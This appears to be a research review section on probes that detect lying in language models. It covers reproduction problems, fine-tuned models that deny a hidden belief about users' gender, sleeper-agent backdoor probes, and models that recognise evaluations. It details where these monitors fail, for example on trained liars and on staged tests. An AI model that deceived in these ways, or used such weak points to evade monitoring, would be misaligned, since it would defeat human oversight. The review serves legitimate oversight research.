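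Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues set it from whole-reply scores, the probe caught 73% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test. The corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This could happen if short replies tend to score high, because they contribute few tokens to the pool but count as much as long replies in the reply scores.

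Cooney and colleagues then tested this type of probe on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts to tell the models to lie about trivia, and kept only questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was 0.84. Balanced accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

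The probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of these. One assumed that every user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores therefore still partly distinguished lies from honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary replies was in the wrong place.

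Fine-tuning may not have caused this failure, since the probe also did little better than guessing when the researchers only prompted a model to keep the same secret about gender. A second probe, which read the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. On those models, a language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

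### Training on text the model did not write

In the Eiffel Tower example, the researchers supplied the statement, and the model only read it. Text from a person or another model is called off-policy, and text that the monitored model wrote itself is called on-policy. Off-policy examples are much easier to collect when the behaviour is rare, but a model's activations may differ between reading a lie and telling one.

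Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes for eight behaviours work when trained on off-policy text. The drop in performance varied by behaviour. Changing the domain generally reduced performance more than using off-policy text did, and deception probes lost the most AUROC. A developer who lacks on-policy examples from the target domain may therefore do better with off-policy text from that domain than with the model's own text from another.

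More varied examples do not always improve accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the simple true statements with a more varied set of deception examples, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Scores rose for some models and fell for others, with no obvious pattern.

### One pair of examples

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One probe had the smallest training set of any monitor, a single contrast pair consisting of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with yes and with no. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe read the last token of the prompt, so it worked before the model had written anything, and its training data contained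 no information about the trigger.

The reasoning in the theory section implies that a single pair can work this well only if the two kinds of prompt are very far apart in the activations. The backdoor training may have produced that separation by teaching the model two sharply different ways of behaving. A model that becomes deceptive gradually, without anyone intending it, might not have this separation. The 13 models of Cooney and colleagues add to this doubt, because they were also deliberately trained to lie and the probes still did poorly on them.

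### Tests that look like tests

Staged examples can mislead in another way if the model represents them as tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama 3.3 that separates evaluation prompts from real use. They computed differences of means from six small training sets at each of 80 layers. The direction they chose for further tests came from pairs in which the model either says it knows it is being tested or denies it.

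This direction had an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions at the same layer averaged 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598. These controls make it unlikely that the probe merely detects formatting. However, the researchers chose the best of the 80 layers on the same dataset they used for the reported result, so 0.816 is probably a little too high.

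They then ran the probe on four datasets used to study deception. It classified as tests 81% of the prompts in the role-playing set, 94% in the set about deliberate underperformance, and all of them in the set about insider trading. If Llama does represent these prompts as artificial, a deception probe that works on them may work less well on lies told in real use. Steering along the direction had little effect on behaviour. It recovered less than 5% of the exam accuracy that the model had lost when told to underperform, while adding a line that suggested the model was in real use recovered 83%.

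### Whether a probe can track belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of reading beliefs from activations, including the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise even in very basic ways. They also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

The labels used to train a truth probe record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. A probe could classify all the training statements correctly by tracking another property that correlates with truth, such as whether people often assert the statement. Popular misconceptions could help test for this because people often assert them even though they are false. But the experimenter would need to know whether the model believes them too.

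One way to address this is to establish what the model believes before labelling its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Cooney and colleagues used a similar rule for their trivia questions. The rule excludes simple ignorance, but they acknowledge that a model might sincerely hold the false belief while playing a role. Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In one widely used set of supposed lies, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels.

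Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in their fine-tuned models using tasks that did not ask about it. The models trained to assume a gender did so in 60% to 78% of new situations, such as a translation in which the verb depends on gender. This is better evidence than a direct answer. However, anyone who can verify a hidden belief already has a way of detecting the lie, so the method can only produce test cases in which the lie can be detected in some way.

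Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead people without making false statements. Even a probe that perfectly tracked what a model believes to be false would miss this kind of deception.

The other reply is that many monitors don't need to track belief. If a direction usually scores higher when a model is misbehaving, it can help to decide which conversations a person or a stronger model should read, whatever it represents. The probes for high-stakes conversations and cyberattacks rely only on this kind of correlation. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly be used this way too, but they reject using them to state with, say, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. On one of the most capable models they tested, their best single-layer detector reached a balanced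 accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies, even after they tried many training sets, sizes and settings.
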